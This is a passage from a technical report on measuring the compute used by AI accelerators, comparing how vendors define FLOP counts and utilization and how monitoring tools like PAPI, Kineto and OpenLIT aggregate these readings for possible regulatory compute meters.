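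A carefully maintained formula can do much better. Pedersen and colleagues also followed the training of a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GPUs for 711 hours. The MFU calculation allowed for the different peak rates of the three number formats used in the run. On average, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point.

Even a good static analysis may fail to predict how many operations unfamiliar GPU code will perform. *Counting Without Running* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which language models predict the FLOP count of GPU kernels from their source code. According to the paper, this is hard because the compiler can add or remove floating-point instructions, and because a value known only at run time can decide whether a kernel runs a branch with extra arithmetic.

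Bolet and colleagues gave language models the compiled instructions along with the source code. They tested 179 combinations of kernel, code variant, GPU and programming system, with five attempts at each. Depending on the model, between 59% and 88% of the FLOP estimates were within a factor of 1.2 of the profiler's count. These results suggest that a compiled program often contains enough information for a rough count. They do not measure the accuracy of XLA's analysis, because the estimates came from language models and the kernels came mostly from scientific and graphics programs.

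All the chips in these comparisons were Nvidia's, except for one AMD GPU in Bolet and colleagues' study. The comparisons would be easy to extend to Trainium, since AWS's profiler reports both a static and a runtime count for the same program. Other vendors' tools are less convenient. The profiler for AI chips from the British company Graphcore shows measured cycles and estimated FLOP, according to Graphcore's *Viewing an Operations Summary*. The estimates are off by default, and there is no measured FLOP count to compare them with.

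### What static estimates do better

For a model made of fixed-size matrix multiplications, with no hidden loops or custom kernels, the static count of its arithmetic is exact. The count takes almost no compute and is the same on every run and every vendor's chip.

Runtime counts are not always repeatable. Bolet and colleagues rejected one test program because its FLOP count varied by 37% between Nvidia GPUs, with the same source code and input. Its threads update the same number, and when two updates collide, one has to be retried, which adds to the count. Matrix multiplications do not normally behave this way, but the example shows that a hardware counter counts the operations executed in a particular run, including those caused by chance events such as collisions.

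Runtime counts also include arithmetic that contributes nothing to the model, such as padding, recomputation and the transposes that AWS's compiler inserts. This extra arithmetic can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a model's mathematics requires 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its developer repeats every forward pass to save memory. The chips then execute 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model exceeds the threshold by a runtime count but not by a static estimate of its arithmetic. The repeated work does not make the model more capable, so the static estimate is the better measure if the threshold is meant to identify capable models.

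### What a verifier would need

A static estimate describes a program, but a developer could submit one program for inspection and run another. To trust the estimate, a verifier would need the compiled program, proof that this program ran on the chips, and the number of times it ran.

A description of the model is not enough to count its operations, as Nvidia's faulty formulas show. The compiled program fixes most of the dimensions and includes any recomputation the compiler added. On TPUs, however, the compiled program is hard for an outsider to check because the compiler is closed-source and its internal program formats are undocumented. Toulme's *from jax to vliw tracing a computation* traces eight lines of JAX through Google's compiler into 250 instruction bundles in five fused kernels. A verifier could compile the developer's source code with the same compiler version and settings and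 compare the result with the program on the chip. This works only if the compiler produces identical output each time.

Where the compiler gives no estimate, as with hand-written kernels and loops of unknown length, the verifier could run each kernel once on a trusted machine, measure its FLOP with a runtime counter, and use that figure instead. AWS's trace already allows this on Trainium. If the amount of work depends on the data, the developer would also have to log how many times each loop ran or how many tokens were sent to each expert.

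According to Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit*, JAX compiles a function the first time it is called with a given combination of input dimensions and number formats, then reuses the compiled program for every later call that matches. A long training job may therefore consist of a few programs that each run many times. This makes it fairly practical to count the runs of each program and multiply them by its FLOP, as in the method described for Trainium.

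The log of executions has to be complete and come from a source the developer can't edit. Profiler settings alone can make it incomplete. When OpenXLA switched on detailed tracing for the attention kernel on a TPU v6e, the trace grew from 19.8 to 127 megabytes and the kernel disappeared from XProf's kernel statistics. A program fingerprint like the one TPU-Z records would be a better starting point than a profiler trace, if something also counted the runs.

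A verifier could set an upper limit on the computation missing from the log by comparing the log with the chip's duty cycle. If the chip was busy for 100 hours and the logged programs account for 98, two hours are unexplained. A TPU v6e performs at most 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour in bf16, so the missing work could not exceed 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that format, or twice as many operations in int8.

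## Why utilization and operation counts differ between chip designs

A utilization of 50% can mean that a chip ran programs half the time, multiplied matrices half the time, reached half its peak FLOP rate, or drew power halfway between idle and its permitted maximum. Operation counts are easier to compare, but they also depend on how each vendor counts padding, number formats and integer arithmetic.

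### The utilization figures side by side

The table groups the main utilization figures by what they measure and includes Nvidia's for comparison.

| Figure | What is divided by what | Period | Origin | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD GPU_UTIL | active cycles ÷ all cycles | chosen by the user | counters | formula |
| Google duty_cycle_pct | cycles spent on programs ÷ all cycles | 5 seconds, adjustable | cycle count | definition |
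| Huawei cube_utilization | core cycles ÷ (clock × cores × duration) | one task | counters and clock | formula, with a misleading description |
| Nvidia Tensor Pipe Activity | matrix-unit cycles ÷ all cycles | up to 30 seconds | counters | definition |
| AMD MFMA Utilization | matrix-unit busy cycles ÷ compute-unit cycles | one kernel | counters | definition |
| Google MXU utilization in XProf | matrix instructions × 8 ÷ cycles | one profile | counters | formula, but not for which chips |
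| AWS Tensor Engine active time | time with an instruction in progress ÷ total time | one profile | instruction trace | definition |
| Huawei mac_ratio | Cube cycles ÷ total cycles | one task or sample | counters | unclear whether total cycles include idle time |
| AMD matrix FLOP/s, percent of peak | FLOP/s ÷ peak at the highest clock | one kernel | counters | definition |
| AWS HFU | hardware_flops ÷ (peak × total time) | one profile | instruction trace | formula |
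| Google tensorcore_util | probably FLOP/s ÷ peak | 10 microseconds per second | samples | ambiguous |
| Intel utilization on Gaudi 2 | power above idle ÷ (power limit − idle power) | moment of reading | power reading | guide describes busy time instead |
| AWS neuron-monitor utilization | not stated | 5 seconds, adjustable | not stated | name only |

Google Cloud has another metric called MXU utilization. OpsRamp, an IT-monitoring product that collects it, lists a 60-second sampling interval and a delay of up to 180 seconds before a reading appears. OpsRamp's description of the metric does not include how Google calculates the percentage.

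### What a percentage can mean

The first three figures in the table measure whether the chip was running any program, although Huawei's also accounts for cores that a task leaves idle. The next five measure how long the matrix unit was busy. AMD's percentage of peak and AWS's HFU compare the operations performed with the most the chip could have done, and Google's tensorcore_util probably does too. The driver code by Elbaz shows that Gaudi 2's figure is scaled power.

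Suppose a chip runs kernels for 0.8 seconds of every second, and its matrix units are busy for 0.4 seconds with the clock at 75% of its maximum. It draws 330 watts, with an idle power of 60 watts and a limit of 600. The possible readings are:

| Meaning of utilization | Reading |
|---|---|
| Any program running | 80% |
| Matrix units busy, share of kernel time | 50% |
| Matrix units busy, share of all time | 40% |
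| Share of peak FLOP, over all time | 30% |
| Scaled power | 50% |

Scaled power matches one of the busy-time readings here only by coincidence.

AMD defines its busy-time reading, MFMA Utilization, over a kernel's duration, so gaps between kernels do not lower it. Nvidia's equivalent, Tensor Pipe Activity, covers the whole collection period, including the gaps. An AMD reading of 50% and an Nvidia reading of 40% could therefore describe the same behavior. AMD's percentage of peak presumably also excludes the gaps, in which case it would be 37.5% in this example.

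Vendors also differ on what counts as busy. AWS treats the Tensor Engine as active when it is processing at least one instruction, even if that instruction only loads weights and does no arithmetic. XProf's formula uses only the count of matrix instructions.

Trainium2 and Trainium3 can be active and still run well below full speed. According to AWS, the chips limit the Tensor Engine when it resumes work after a quiet period, to prevent a current surge. On Trainium2, the engine starts at about 50% of full utilization and takes about 3 microseconds to reach 100%. A full-size matrix instruction normally takes about 0.4 microseconds, so a program that works in very short bursts could do little more than half the usual arithmetic per active microsecond. The effect on the reference multiplication would be negligible, because it keeps one core busy for about 28 milliseconds.

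### Padding an inner dimension of 100

Multiplying an 8192 × 100 matrix by a 100 × 8192 matrix takes 2 × 8192² × 100 = 1.34 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The inner dimension of 100 isn't a multiple of the block size in most matrix units, so the hardware or software pads it with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. Padding to 112 raises the count to 1.50 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, padding to 128 raises it to 1.72 × 10¹⁰, and padding to 256 raises it to 3.44 × 10¹⁰, which is 2.56 times the count without padding.

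| Count | Inner dimension | FLOP, × 10¹⁰ | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static estimate from the matrix sizes | 100 | 1.34 | certain |
| Trainium hardware_flops | 100 | 1.34 | follows from AWS's formula, if the compiler adds no zeros |
| AMD matrix-operation counter | 104, 112, 128 or more | 1.40, 1.50, 1.72 or more | depends on the kernel |
| Ascend, from FP16 Cube cycles | 112 | 1.50 | follows from the block size of the 351x design |
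| Nvidia, counted by Nsight Compute | 128, if tiles are 64 deep | at least 1.72 | depends on the kernel |
| TPU with 128 × 128 arrays, from matrix instructions | 128 | 1.72 | inferred from the array size |
| TPU with 256 × 256 arrays, from matrix instructions | 256 | 3.44 | inferred from the array size |
| Gaudi | unknown | unknown | Intel's guides name no operation counter |

For Trainium, AWS counts only active rows and columns. The job takes 1,024 matrix instructions, each using 100 of the array's 128 rows, and the total equals the mathematical count. The engine takes as long as it would with all 128 rows, so HFU cannot exceed 78% on this job even if the engine never pauses, in which case a busy-time figure would show 100%.

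AMD's MI250X has FP16 matrix instructions that cover 16 or 8 numbers along the inner dimension, which must therefore be padded to at least 112 or 104, respectively. A kernel may also load the data in blocks that are longer in that dimension and multiply the zeros at the end. We can't tell from AMD's documentation which kernel its library will choose, but we could work out the padding from the counter's reading, which should be about 27.3 million for 104, 29.4 million for 112 and 33.6 million for 128.

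**TPU.** If each matrix instruction covers eight rows, the job takes 65,536 instructions on a 128 × 128 array and 32,768 on a 256 × 256 array. On a TPU v6e, XProf could therefore show 1.34 × 10¹⁰ FLOP from the compiler while the hardware counter implied 3.44 × 10¹⁰. Both would be correct, because the compiler figure counts the requested arithmetic and the hardware figure counts the capacity of the array cells that the job occupied.

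On Ascend, cube_fops should be 1.50 × 10¹⁰ if msprof calculates it from Cube cycles, or 1.34 × 10¹⁰ if it uses the matrix sizes. Either figure would be half as large if Huawei counts a multiply-add as one operation. For 8-bit integers, the Cube's blocks are 32 deep, so the padded dimension is 128.

**Gaudi.** *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) notes that Gaudi's compiler resizes the matrix units to suit each multiplication. Even with a published cycle counter, an outsider would need to know the chosen size to convert cycles into FLOP.

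On Nvidia chips, padding can affect the outer dimensions as well. The 256 × 160 kernel that Pedersen and colleagues mention probably uses tiles 64 deep, judging by its name. It would pad both the columns and the inner dimension, bringing the total to 1.74 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, 30% above the mathematical count. Kernels can also round up the number of tiles. A matrix with 1,280 rows fits exactly into five tiles of 256, but a kernel that processes tiles in pairs computes six and does 20% more arithmetic.

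The difference is usually much smaller for large matrices. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests, the excess averaged around 5% and peaked at about 12% for randomly chosen sizes of at least 4,096. Below 512, it could be over 50%. Correcting for padding reduced the average error of their utilization estimate for FP16 on the H100 from 1.90 percentage points to 0.06, so padding explained nearly all of the error in that test.

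### Counting an FP8 training step both ways

A raw count weights every operation equally, whatever its number format. A bf16-equivalent count, such as AWS's adjusted_hardware_flops or XProf's normalized rate, weights each operation by the time it should take on the chip at peak speed.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 million tokens in one step. By the usual formula, the step requires 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If 90% of these operations use FP8 and the rest use bf16, then:

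bf16-equivalent FLOP = bf16 FLOP + FP8 FLOP × (bf16 peak ÷ FP8 peak)

| Chip | FP8 peak ÷ bf16 peak | Raw FLOP | bf16-equivalent FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trainium, Gaudi 3 | 1 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.80 × 10¹⁶ |
| H100, MI355X, Trainium2 | 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.64 × 10¹⁶ |
| Trainium3, using MXFP8 | 4 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.56 × 10¹⁶ |

(The Gaudi 3 ratio comes from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that gives a single peak of roughly 1,800 trillion FLOP/s for both formats.)

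The equivalent count falls by two-thirds between the first and last rows, although the training is the same. A developer could therefore lower its bf16-equivalent total by moving to a newer chip.

Utilization depends on the format in the same way. If the step runs on an H100 at 540 trillion FLOP/s, utilization is 55% of the bf16 peak but 27% of the FP8 peak. Pedersen and colleagues solve this by calculating an effective peak for the mixture:

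effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum over formats of (FLOP in the format ÷ peak for the format)

The result here is about 1,800 trillion FLOP/s, which makes utilization 30%. Dividing the bf16-equivalent rate by the bf16 peak also gives 30%.

This correction affected MFU in the 6,144-GPU training run that Pedersen and colleagues followed. When engineers switched from a mixture of formats to bf16 alone for debugging, FLOP per second stayed about the same, but MFU rose because the effective peak had fallen.

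The weights are also only theoretical. On Nvidia's GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured multiplications of at least 4,096 × 4,096 and found that FP8 was 3.27 times as fast as TF32, and bf16 was 1.78 times as fast. FP8 was therefore about 1.84 times as fast as bf16, below the theoretical factor of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, was 3.4 times as fast as bf16, below the theoretical factor of four. A weight of 0.5 slightly understates the chip time FP8 work takes.

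### Scaling factors, sparsity and integers

Part of this shortfall comes from *block scaling*, because the chip has to fetch and apply a scaling factor for each group of numbers. If the groups in the reference multiplication contain 32 numbers along the inner dimension, each result combines 256 groups, and counting one scaling operation per group would add 2³⁴ operations, or 1.6%, to the total. AWS's formula leaves these operations out, while AMD's and Huawei's definitions don't mention them.

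AMD's definitions don't settle whether a sparse multiplication counts in full or at half, and AWS's multipliers have no entry for sparse operations.

Integer arithmetic creates the largest gap, because an 8-bit integer version of the reference multiplication contains no floating-point operations. AMD would report zero matrix FLOP and 2⁴⁰ integer operations, while AWS's hardware_flops and XProf's FLOP column would apparently both show 2⁴⁰. Huawei describes cube_fops as floating-point operations, so its reading could be zero or some other number. Developers often run trained models in 8-bit integers, so a meter that covered inference would need the same rule for integer operations on every chip.

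Adding AMD's integer and floating-point totals would not fully solve the problem because, according to AMD, its profiler counts every integer operation on the vector units as one, whatever the instruction, but a floating-point multiply-add as two. Huawei's *ArithmeticUtilization (Time Consumptions and Percentages of Cube and Vector Instructions)* lists the share of Vector cycles spent on 16-bit integers, but the accompanying operation count covers only floating point. These omissions matter little for AI models.

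The format a user selects can also differ from the one the hardware records. Pedersen and colleagues found that Nvidia's matrix library may send TF32 work to kernels that make heavy use of the FP16 hardware. A meter that weighted operations by format would have to specify whether the weights apply to the selected format or the recorded one.

### Choosing the peak

Utilization given as a share of peak is accurate only if it uses the right peak, and it is easy to use the wrong one. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, the reference page for a training library's FLOP formulas, lists a function that calculates MFU with a default H100 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is the FP8 peak and twice the bf16 peak. With that default, a bf16 job running at 400 trillion FLOP/s would have a calculated MFU of 20% instead of the correct 40%.

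Calculating peak throughput from the wrong clock speed can also distort utilization. On the H100, the matrix units run at up to 1,830 MHz in 16-bit formats, although the chip's general maximum is 1,980 MHz. Using the higher speed gives a peak of 1,070 trillion FLOP/s instead of 989 trillion, which lowers every utilization figure by about 8%.

Chips often cannot sustain their highest clock. During a steady 16,384 × 16,384 matrix multiplication in bf16, Pedersen and colleagues saw an H100's clock range from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz. At that mean speed, matrix units that never paused would have a busy-cycle percentage of 100% but reach only 74% of the advertised peak, or about 730 trillion FLOP/s.

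One alternative is to measure the peak. AMD's *Profile Mode*, part of an older profiler guide, includes a benchmark that runs a known number of operations and records the rate. In its example, a chip reached 41.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 on its matrix units. AMD's *Analyze Mode* shows a theoretical FP64 peak of 45.3 trillion. If both examples come from the same model of chip, the measured peak was 91% of the theoretical one. A measured peak is more realistic for judging software, but it varies with the machine's software and cooling, so it is a less stable unit for a regulator.

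The achieved rate and the peak rate must also cover the same hardware. AWS's Total Device Runtime adds up the running time of every core, so eight cores running in parallel for 10 seconds total 80 seconds. Dividing the FLOP of all eight by 80 seconds gives the average rate for one core, and comparing that with the peak of all eight would understate utilization eightfold. A similar mismatch could cause a twofold error with a logical core made of two physical cores, or with an MI250X, whose two dies appear as separate devices.

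Finally, the time in the denominator may be averaged over different periods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady execution, but its figure of 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts is a median. The formula omits attention, which usually accounts for more of the arithmetic as texts get longer, so the hardware's actual utilization may have dropped less than the MFU did.

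### Measurements across vendors

Published comparisons of chips often avoid the vendors' utilization figures. Researchers time a multiplication of known size and calculate:

share of peak = 2MNK ÷ (time × advertised peak)

This definition excludes padding on every chip, so the numerator at least is comparable.

*Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of language-model training on supercomputers, gives realistic peaks for chips from Nvidia and AMD. It measured the A100 and one die of the MI250X on 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, and took the figure for Nvidia's GH200 from an Nvidia guide. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an independent measurement of AMD's MI300X. All the rates are for 16-bit arithmetic.

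| Chip | Measured, trillion FLOP/s | Advertised, trillion FLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 280 | 312 | 90% |
| Nvidia GH200 | 813 | 989 | 82% |
| AMD MI250X, one die | 125 | 191.5 | 65% |
| AMD MI300X | about 620 | 1,307 | 47% |

The survey attributes the MI300X's low share to AMD's immature software. Power limits may also contribute, as they probably did when Schieffer and colleagues ran both dies of an MI250X. Newer software could change the figure considerably on the same chip.

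The choice between advertised and measured peaks can reverse a utilization ranking. Suppose a training job runs at 170 trillion FLOP/s on an A100 and at 100 trillion on one MI250X die. The A100 reaches 54% of its advertised peak and the MI250X die 52%, but the A100 reaches 61% of its measured peak and the MI250X die 80%.

*Democratizing AI* used a formula to calculate "model flops" for its training runs and reported them as a percentage of each peak. A small experiment confirmed that the formula matched the total from Nsight Compute, which counts every operation executed. If the tested program recomputed its forward pass, the formula must have included the repeated work, and the percentages would be closer to HFU than to MFU, despite the name "model flops".

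A high share of peak doesn't necessarily mean high speed. In *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019), Google's TPU v2 reached about 99% of its peak on convolution, the main operation in many image models. Nvidia's V100 reached about 97% on matrix multiplication with its general arithmetic units, and its share was 9–31% lower with its matrix units. But the matrix units have a much higher peak, so they can still deliver far more FLOP per second at a lower share of it.

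*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* compared Gaudi 2 with the H100 on FP8 multiplications. It calculated throughput by dividing the theoretical FLOP by the measured time, which excluded converting numbers to FP8, and used a peak of 865 trillion FLOP/s for Gaudi 2. Gaudi 2 reached a higher share of its peak than the H100, especially on small matrices. For matrices about 1,000 wide, Gaudi 2 was also faster, although its peak is less than half the H100's.

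The power readings from the same tests cast doubt on Gaudi's utilization figure. Gaudi 2 drew less than its rated 600 watts, while the H100 came close to its 700-watt maximum even at moderate utilization. If a Gaudi 2 reached 90% of its peak FLOP rate at 480 watts, the driver's formula, which scales power draw, would give 78%. The same formula would give nearly 100% for an H100 running a job that used a moderate share of its peak, so the busier chip would appear less busy.

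## Software layers that read several vendors' chips

Several software layers collect readings from different vendors' chips through one interface, so a compute meter's operator would not have to learn every vendor's tools. However, these layers mostly pass on the vendors' figures without making them comparable. Readings that share a name have usually just been grouped together, and may not measure the same thing.

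### PAPI and its components

PAPI, the Performance Application Programming Interface, is a library from the University of Tennessee for reading performance counters. A program uses the same few functions to start, read and stop a count on any supported chip. A separate *component* for each kind of hardware translates these calls into the vendor's own. *Advancements of PAPI for the exascale generation* (Jagode, Danalis and colleagues, 2025) describes the components for Nvidia and Intel GPUs. The AMD components have changed since the paper was published.

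| Chips | Component | Readings | Vendor software underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD GPUs | rocp_sdk | performance counters | ROCprofiler-SDK |
| AMD GPUs | amd_smi | power, temperature and similar | AMD SMI |
| Nvidia GPUs | cuda | performance counters | CUPTI, Nsight Perf SDK |
| Nvidia GPUs | nvml | power, temperature and similar | NVML |
| Intel GPUs | intel_gpu | performance counters | oneAPI Level Zero |

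PAPI 7.2.0 added the component rocp_sdk in June 2025 (Jagode, 2025, *Announcing PAPI 7.2.0 Release*). Its predecessor, rocm, works only with older versions of ROCm. In Kaufmann (2025), *ROCm component with ROCm 7.0*, a user reports that rocm no longer compiles, and Jagode replies that PAPI will soon deprecate it.

The old and new AMD components conflict if both are active. A proposed fix, *resolve contentious AMD components* (dbarry9, 2026), would select rocp_sdk by default from ROCm 6.3.2 onwards, because earlier releases of ROCprofiler-SDK have known bugs. The same PAPI call on the same chip could therefore run through different vendor code, depending on the ROCm version. The fix would also let users switch off any component with an environment variable, which could disable a meter built on PAPI.

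PAPI can't remove the limits of the software underneath it. Per-kernel counting makes kernels run one after another on Intel's GPUs, as it does on AMD's, so a meter that runs permanently would need the mode that lets a program read the counters at any time. Jagode and colleagues tested that mode on an Intel GPU during matrix multiplications, reading the counters every 200 milliseconds. The GPU-time counter correctly advanced by about 200 milliseconds between readings, which is a reasonable check of the timing but doesn't show whether the mode counts operations accurately.

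AMD's advice on PAPI is inconsistent. Its ROCprofiler-SDK manual directs users to PAPI for device counting, but *Configuring runtime options*, a guide to another AMD profiler, recommends against using PAPI for GPU counters because it cannot collect CPU and GPU counters at the same time. This limitation would matter little to a meter that reads only GPU counters.

The readings are *native events*, the vendor's own counters under the vendor's own names. For the reference multiplication, AMD's bf16 matrix counter should read about 2.1 billion through PAPI, in units of 512 FLOP. An Nvidia counter for matrix instructions would read about 268 million on a chip whose matrix instructions perform 4,096 FLOP each. Both readings represent 2⁴⁰ FLOP, but their sum of 2.4 billion is meaningless, so the meter's operator still has to know what each vendor counts.

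### Standard names for CPU events

On CPUs, PAPI also defines *preset events*, which are standard names for common quantities. For example, PAPI_FP_OPS stands for floating-point operations. For each type of processor, PAPI's developers choose the native event, or combination of events, that comes closest to that meaning.

Sometimes a chip has no native event that closely matches a preset. AlmaLinux's *papi 701eventupdate.patch*, a set of updates to PAPI's event definitions, assigns the same native event to three presets on AMD's Zen 2 processors: all floating-point operations, single-precision operations and double-precision operations. A program that performed a billion single-precision operations would also appear to have performed a billion double-precision ones, and adding the two counts would double the true total. According to a note in the file, the event may also produce no useful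 data on Linux kernels that lack a certain feature.

Jagode and colleagues explain why FLOP presets are hard to define. Most processors count floating-point instructions, and one instruction may perform one or many operations. Some Intel processors don't distinguish fused multiply-adds from other instructions, and some AMD processors don't separate single from double precision. The names and descriptions of native events can also be misleading or wrong.

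PAPI's Counter Analysis Toolkit therefore works out what events mean by experiment. It runs small programs with known behavior and records every event of interest during each run. The readings form a matrix A, with a row for each program and a column for each event, and the known FLOP counts form a vector b. The toolkit then looks for weights x that satisfy:

A · x = b

For example, suppose one program executes 1,000 ordinary additions and another executes 1,000 vector additions that each handle four numbers. The first performs 1,000 FLOP and the second 4,000. If one event counts only the ordinary instructions and another counts only the vector instructions, their weights must be 1 and 4. Real readings contain noise, and many events overlap, so the toolkit has to filter out events that fit only by chance.

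The toolkit's floating-point tests for particular vector instructions cover CPUs, but the method would suit accelerators well. Matrix multiplications of known sizes and formats could help identify Huawei's 110 numbered counters or some of the thousands that Google exposes on TPUs. The weights would be valid only for the chip design they were measured on.

Accelerators have barely any presets so far. PAPI 7.2.0 introduced the first ones for devices other than CPUs, starting with Nvidia's GPUs.

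### Chips that PAPI does not reach

PAPI's published component descriptions and its 7.2.0 announcement do not mention a component for TPU, Trainium, Gaudi or Ascend. The Intel component reads the company's Ponte Vecchio GPUs, which use different software from Gaudi. Jagode (2026) described the support for AI-focused chips as "early efforts" in an invitation to a PAPI meeting in February 2026, *Invitation to participate in PAPI BoF*.

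*PAPI Support for Specialized AI Architectures* (Tahmid and Jagode, 2025) attributes the difficulty to a lack of traditional hardware counters on these chips. That is too sweeping now, since XProf gives access to raw counters on TPUs and Huawei's msprof reads counters on Ascend. A normal PAPI component seems feasible for either chip.

Their alternative is *software-defined events*. A program or library keeps its own count in an ordinary variable and registers the variable with PAPI, which lets other software read it like a hardware counter. For example, a matrix library could add 2⁴⁰ to such a variable after every reference multiplication. The simplest kind of event adds no overhead if the program already keeps the count.

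Tahmid and Jagode tried the approach on ordinary processors with HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves linear equations in mixed precision. Their events covered memory traffic, network traffic and the use of number formats such as FP16. The software counts differed from the hardware counts by 0.31% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. The average is small because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled, and a single comparison could easily be off by 5%. These figures also combine arithmetic with data traffic, and they come from processors whose hardware counters were available for checking.

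The bigger problem for a compute meter is that the developer maintains the count and could falsify it. The same problem applies to the FLOP counter that AWS's runtime might keep in shared memory.

### Kineto collects times

PyTorch's profiler uses the Kineto library to combine host and accelerator events into one timeline. PyTorch records each operator that the program calls, and Kineto gives the call an identification number. The vendor's tracing library attaches that number to the device work that follows. Kineto can then link a matrix multiplication in the Python program to the kernel that carried it out, even if the chip started the kernel much later.

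Kineto has built-in support for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Intel's *Kineto Supported Profiler Tool (Prototype)* describes an early version for Intel's. Other vendors can attach through PrivateUse1, a device slot that PyTorch reserves for hardware whose code is outside the main project. PyTorch's *Profiler Integration* (2025), updated in July 2026, offers them two routes:

- In the older one, the vendor supplies functions that record events and measure the time between them. PyTorch can then show how long each operator took.
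- In the Kineto route, the vendor registers a plugin that adds each kernel to the timeline with its start and end times, its identification number and a link to the host event.

Neither route gets an operation count from the vendor. If the timeline shows the reference multiplication as a kernel lasting 2 milliseconds, calculating its rate of 550 trillion FLOP/s also requires the operation count, 2⁴⁰ FLOP, which has to come from another source, such as PyTorch's own formulas.

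A plugin can also be present but record very little. The sample plugin that PyTorch supplies for vendors to copy records only when the profiling session began and ended. Until a vendor extends it, the profile contains no kernel data.

AWS uses PyTorch's PrivateUse1 slot for Trainium. According to AWS, profiles collected through environment variables alone don't link PyTorch operators to their execution on the device, and the host and device timelines use different clocks that are not exactly synchronized. Simple timing from the host can be badly wrong. A model may appear to run in 0.2 milliseconds because the program measured only the time taken to queue the work.

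Huawei's PyTorch extension for Ascend also uses PrivateUse1, but it includes its own version of the profiler, with FLOP formulas for Ascend. IBM's Spyre accelerator needs a special build of Kineto, according to torch-spyre's *PyTorch Profiler on Spyre*. Torch-spyre's *Device Monitoring with aiu-smi* describes a separate program, aiu-smi, that reports Spyre's hardware counters. It prints the utilization of the chip's compute array along with power and memory readings, and it requires no change to the user's code. A meter for Spyre would probably be built on aiu-smi rather than the PyTorch profiler.

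### One metric through two back ends

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for naming and transmitting monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for GPU metrics*, still marked as in development, defines hw.gpu.utilization as the "fraction of time spent in a specific task", where the task is encoding video, decoding video or general work. It defines no metric for FLOP. The standard's list of hardware types includes batteries and tape drives but has no entry for TPUs or other non-GPU AI accelerators.

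The definition rules out Gaudi 2's utilization figure, which is scaled power rather than a fraction of time. But an exporter, the program that publishes a chip's readings for collection, could still use the standard name for it, because Prometheus does not check how a reading was measured. A Gaudi 2 that drew 330 watts with a 600-watt limit would then appear at 0.5, the same as an AMD chip that was active half the time.

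OpenLIT is a collector built on these conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions* lists a more detailed metric of its own, hw.gpu.pipe.utilization, which has different sets of values for Nvidia and AMD chips. On Nvidia, it uses DCGM's pipe-activity readings, which have separate values for the matrix units ("tensor") and for general arithmetic in FP16, FP32 and FP64. On AMD, it uses percentages from the EVAL_FLOPS fields in RDC, AMD's data-center tool, which cover FP16, FP32 and FP64 but have no value for the matrix units.

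Suppose an H100 and an MI300X each run FP16 matrix multiplications, with matrix units busy for 80% of cycles and clocks at 75% of maximum. AMD's field name suggests a share of peak FLOP/s. If that is right, and if the share includes matrix operations, OpenLIT would report:

| hw.gpu.pipe.utilization | H100 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| tensor | 0.80 | no value |
| fp16 | about 0 | 0.60 |

The two chips behave identically, but a dashboard that compared their fp16 values would show the H100 as idle. Multiplying each fp16 value by the chip's peak would give 784 trillion FLOP/s for the MI300X and almost nothing for the H100, which is performing about 593 trillion. Using the tensor value for the H100 would give 791 trillion, a third too high, because that value does not account for the slower clock.

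Converting to a percentage also discards the most useful information. AMD's hardware can count matrix operations by format, but a collector that receives only a percentage has to reconstruct the count from an assumed peak.

OpenLIT labels each reading as coming from DCGM or RDC. A meter could use the label to apply a different formula to each vendor's readings, but its designer would then need the vendor-specific knowledge that a common metric was meant to make unnecessary. OpenLIT also warns users not to add together or treat as equivalent three of its similar utilization readings for Nvidia chips.

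The source of a single metric on one chip can change between samples. OpenLIT can be set to read an Nvidia chip's overall utilization from DCGM, but if DCGM returns a blank sample, OpenLIT switches to Nvidia's simpler NVML library until DCGM recovers. An auditor would therefore have to check the source of each sample.

OpenLIT's *Metrics Reference* describes another feature that would be more useful for a meter. It counts kernel launches by name without changes to the user's program, and a meter could multiply each count by the kernel's FLOP. But it works only for Nvidia chips under Linux, and if a program replays a recorded sequence of kernels, OpenLIT counts one replay and can't detect how many kernels it contains. For TPUs, OpenLIT only forwards selected readings from another exporter.

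### HAMi and the Chinese vendors

HAMi is open-source software for sharing accelerators among programs in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. In July 2026 it became an incubating project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes. HAMi has a Prometheus-compatible endpoint for monitoring accelerator use across a cluster (CNCF, 2026). The release notes for HAMi 2.9.0 list more than ten vendors, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Kunlunxin, as well as Nvidia, AMD and AWS.

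HAMi's support for several vendors' chips mostly concerns assigning chips to programs. Alauda's *Monitor HAMi Usage*, a guide from a company that distributes HAMi, explains that HAMi does not install the vendors' monitoring components. Nvidia's readings come from an exporter based on DCGM and Ascend's from Huawei's NPU Exporter, so any difference in how the two define a reading remains in the dashboard.

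With one of HAMi's methods for dividing an Ascend chip among programs, the compute utilization reported for each program is the figure for the whole chip. If four programs share a chip that is 80% utilized, all four show 80%, and adding them gives 320%. With another method, HAMi provides no readings for individual programs. A meter should therefore collect one reading per physical chip, not per program.

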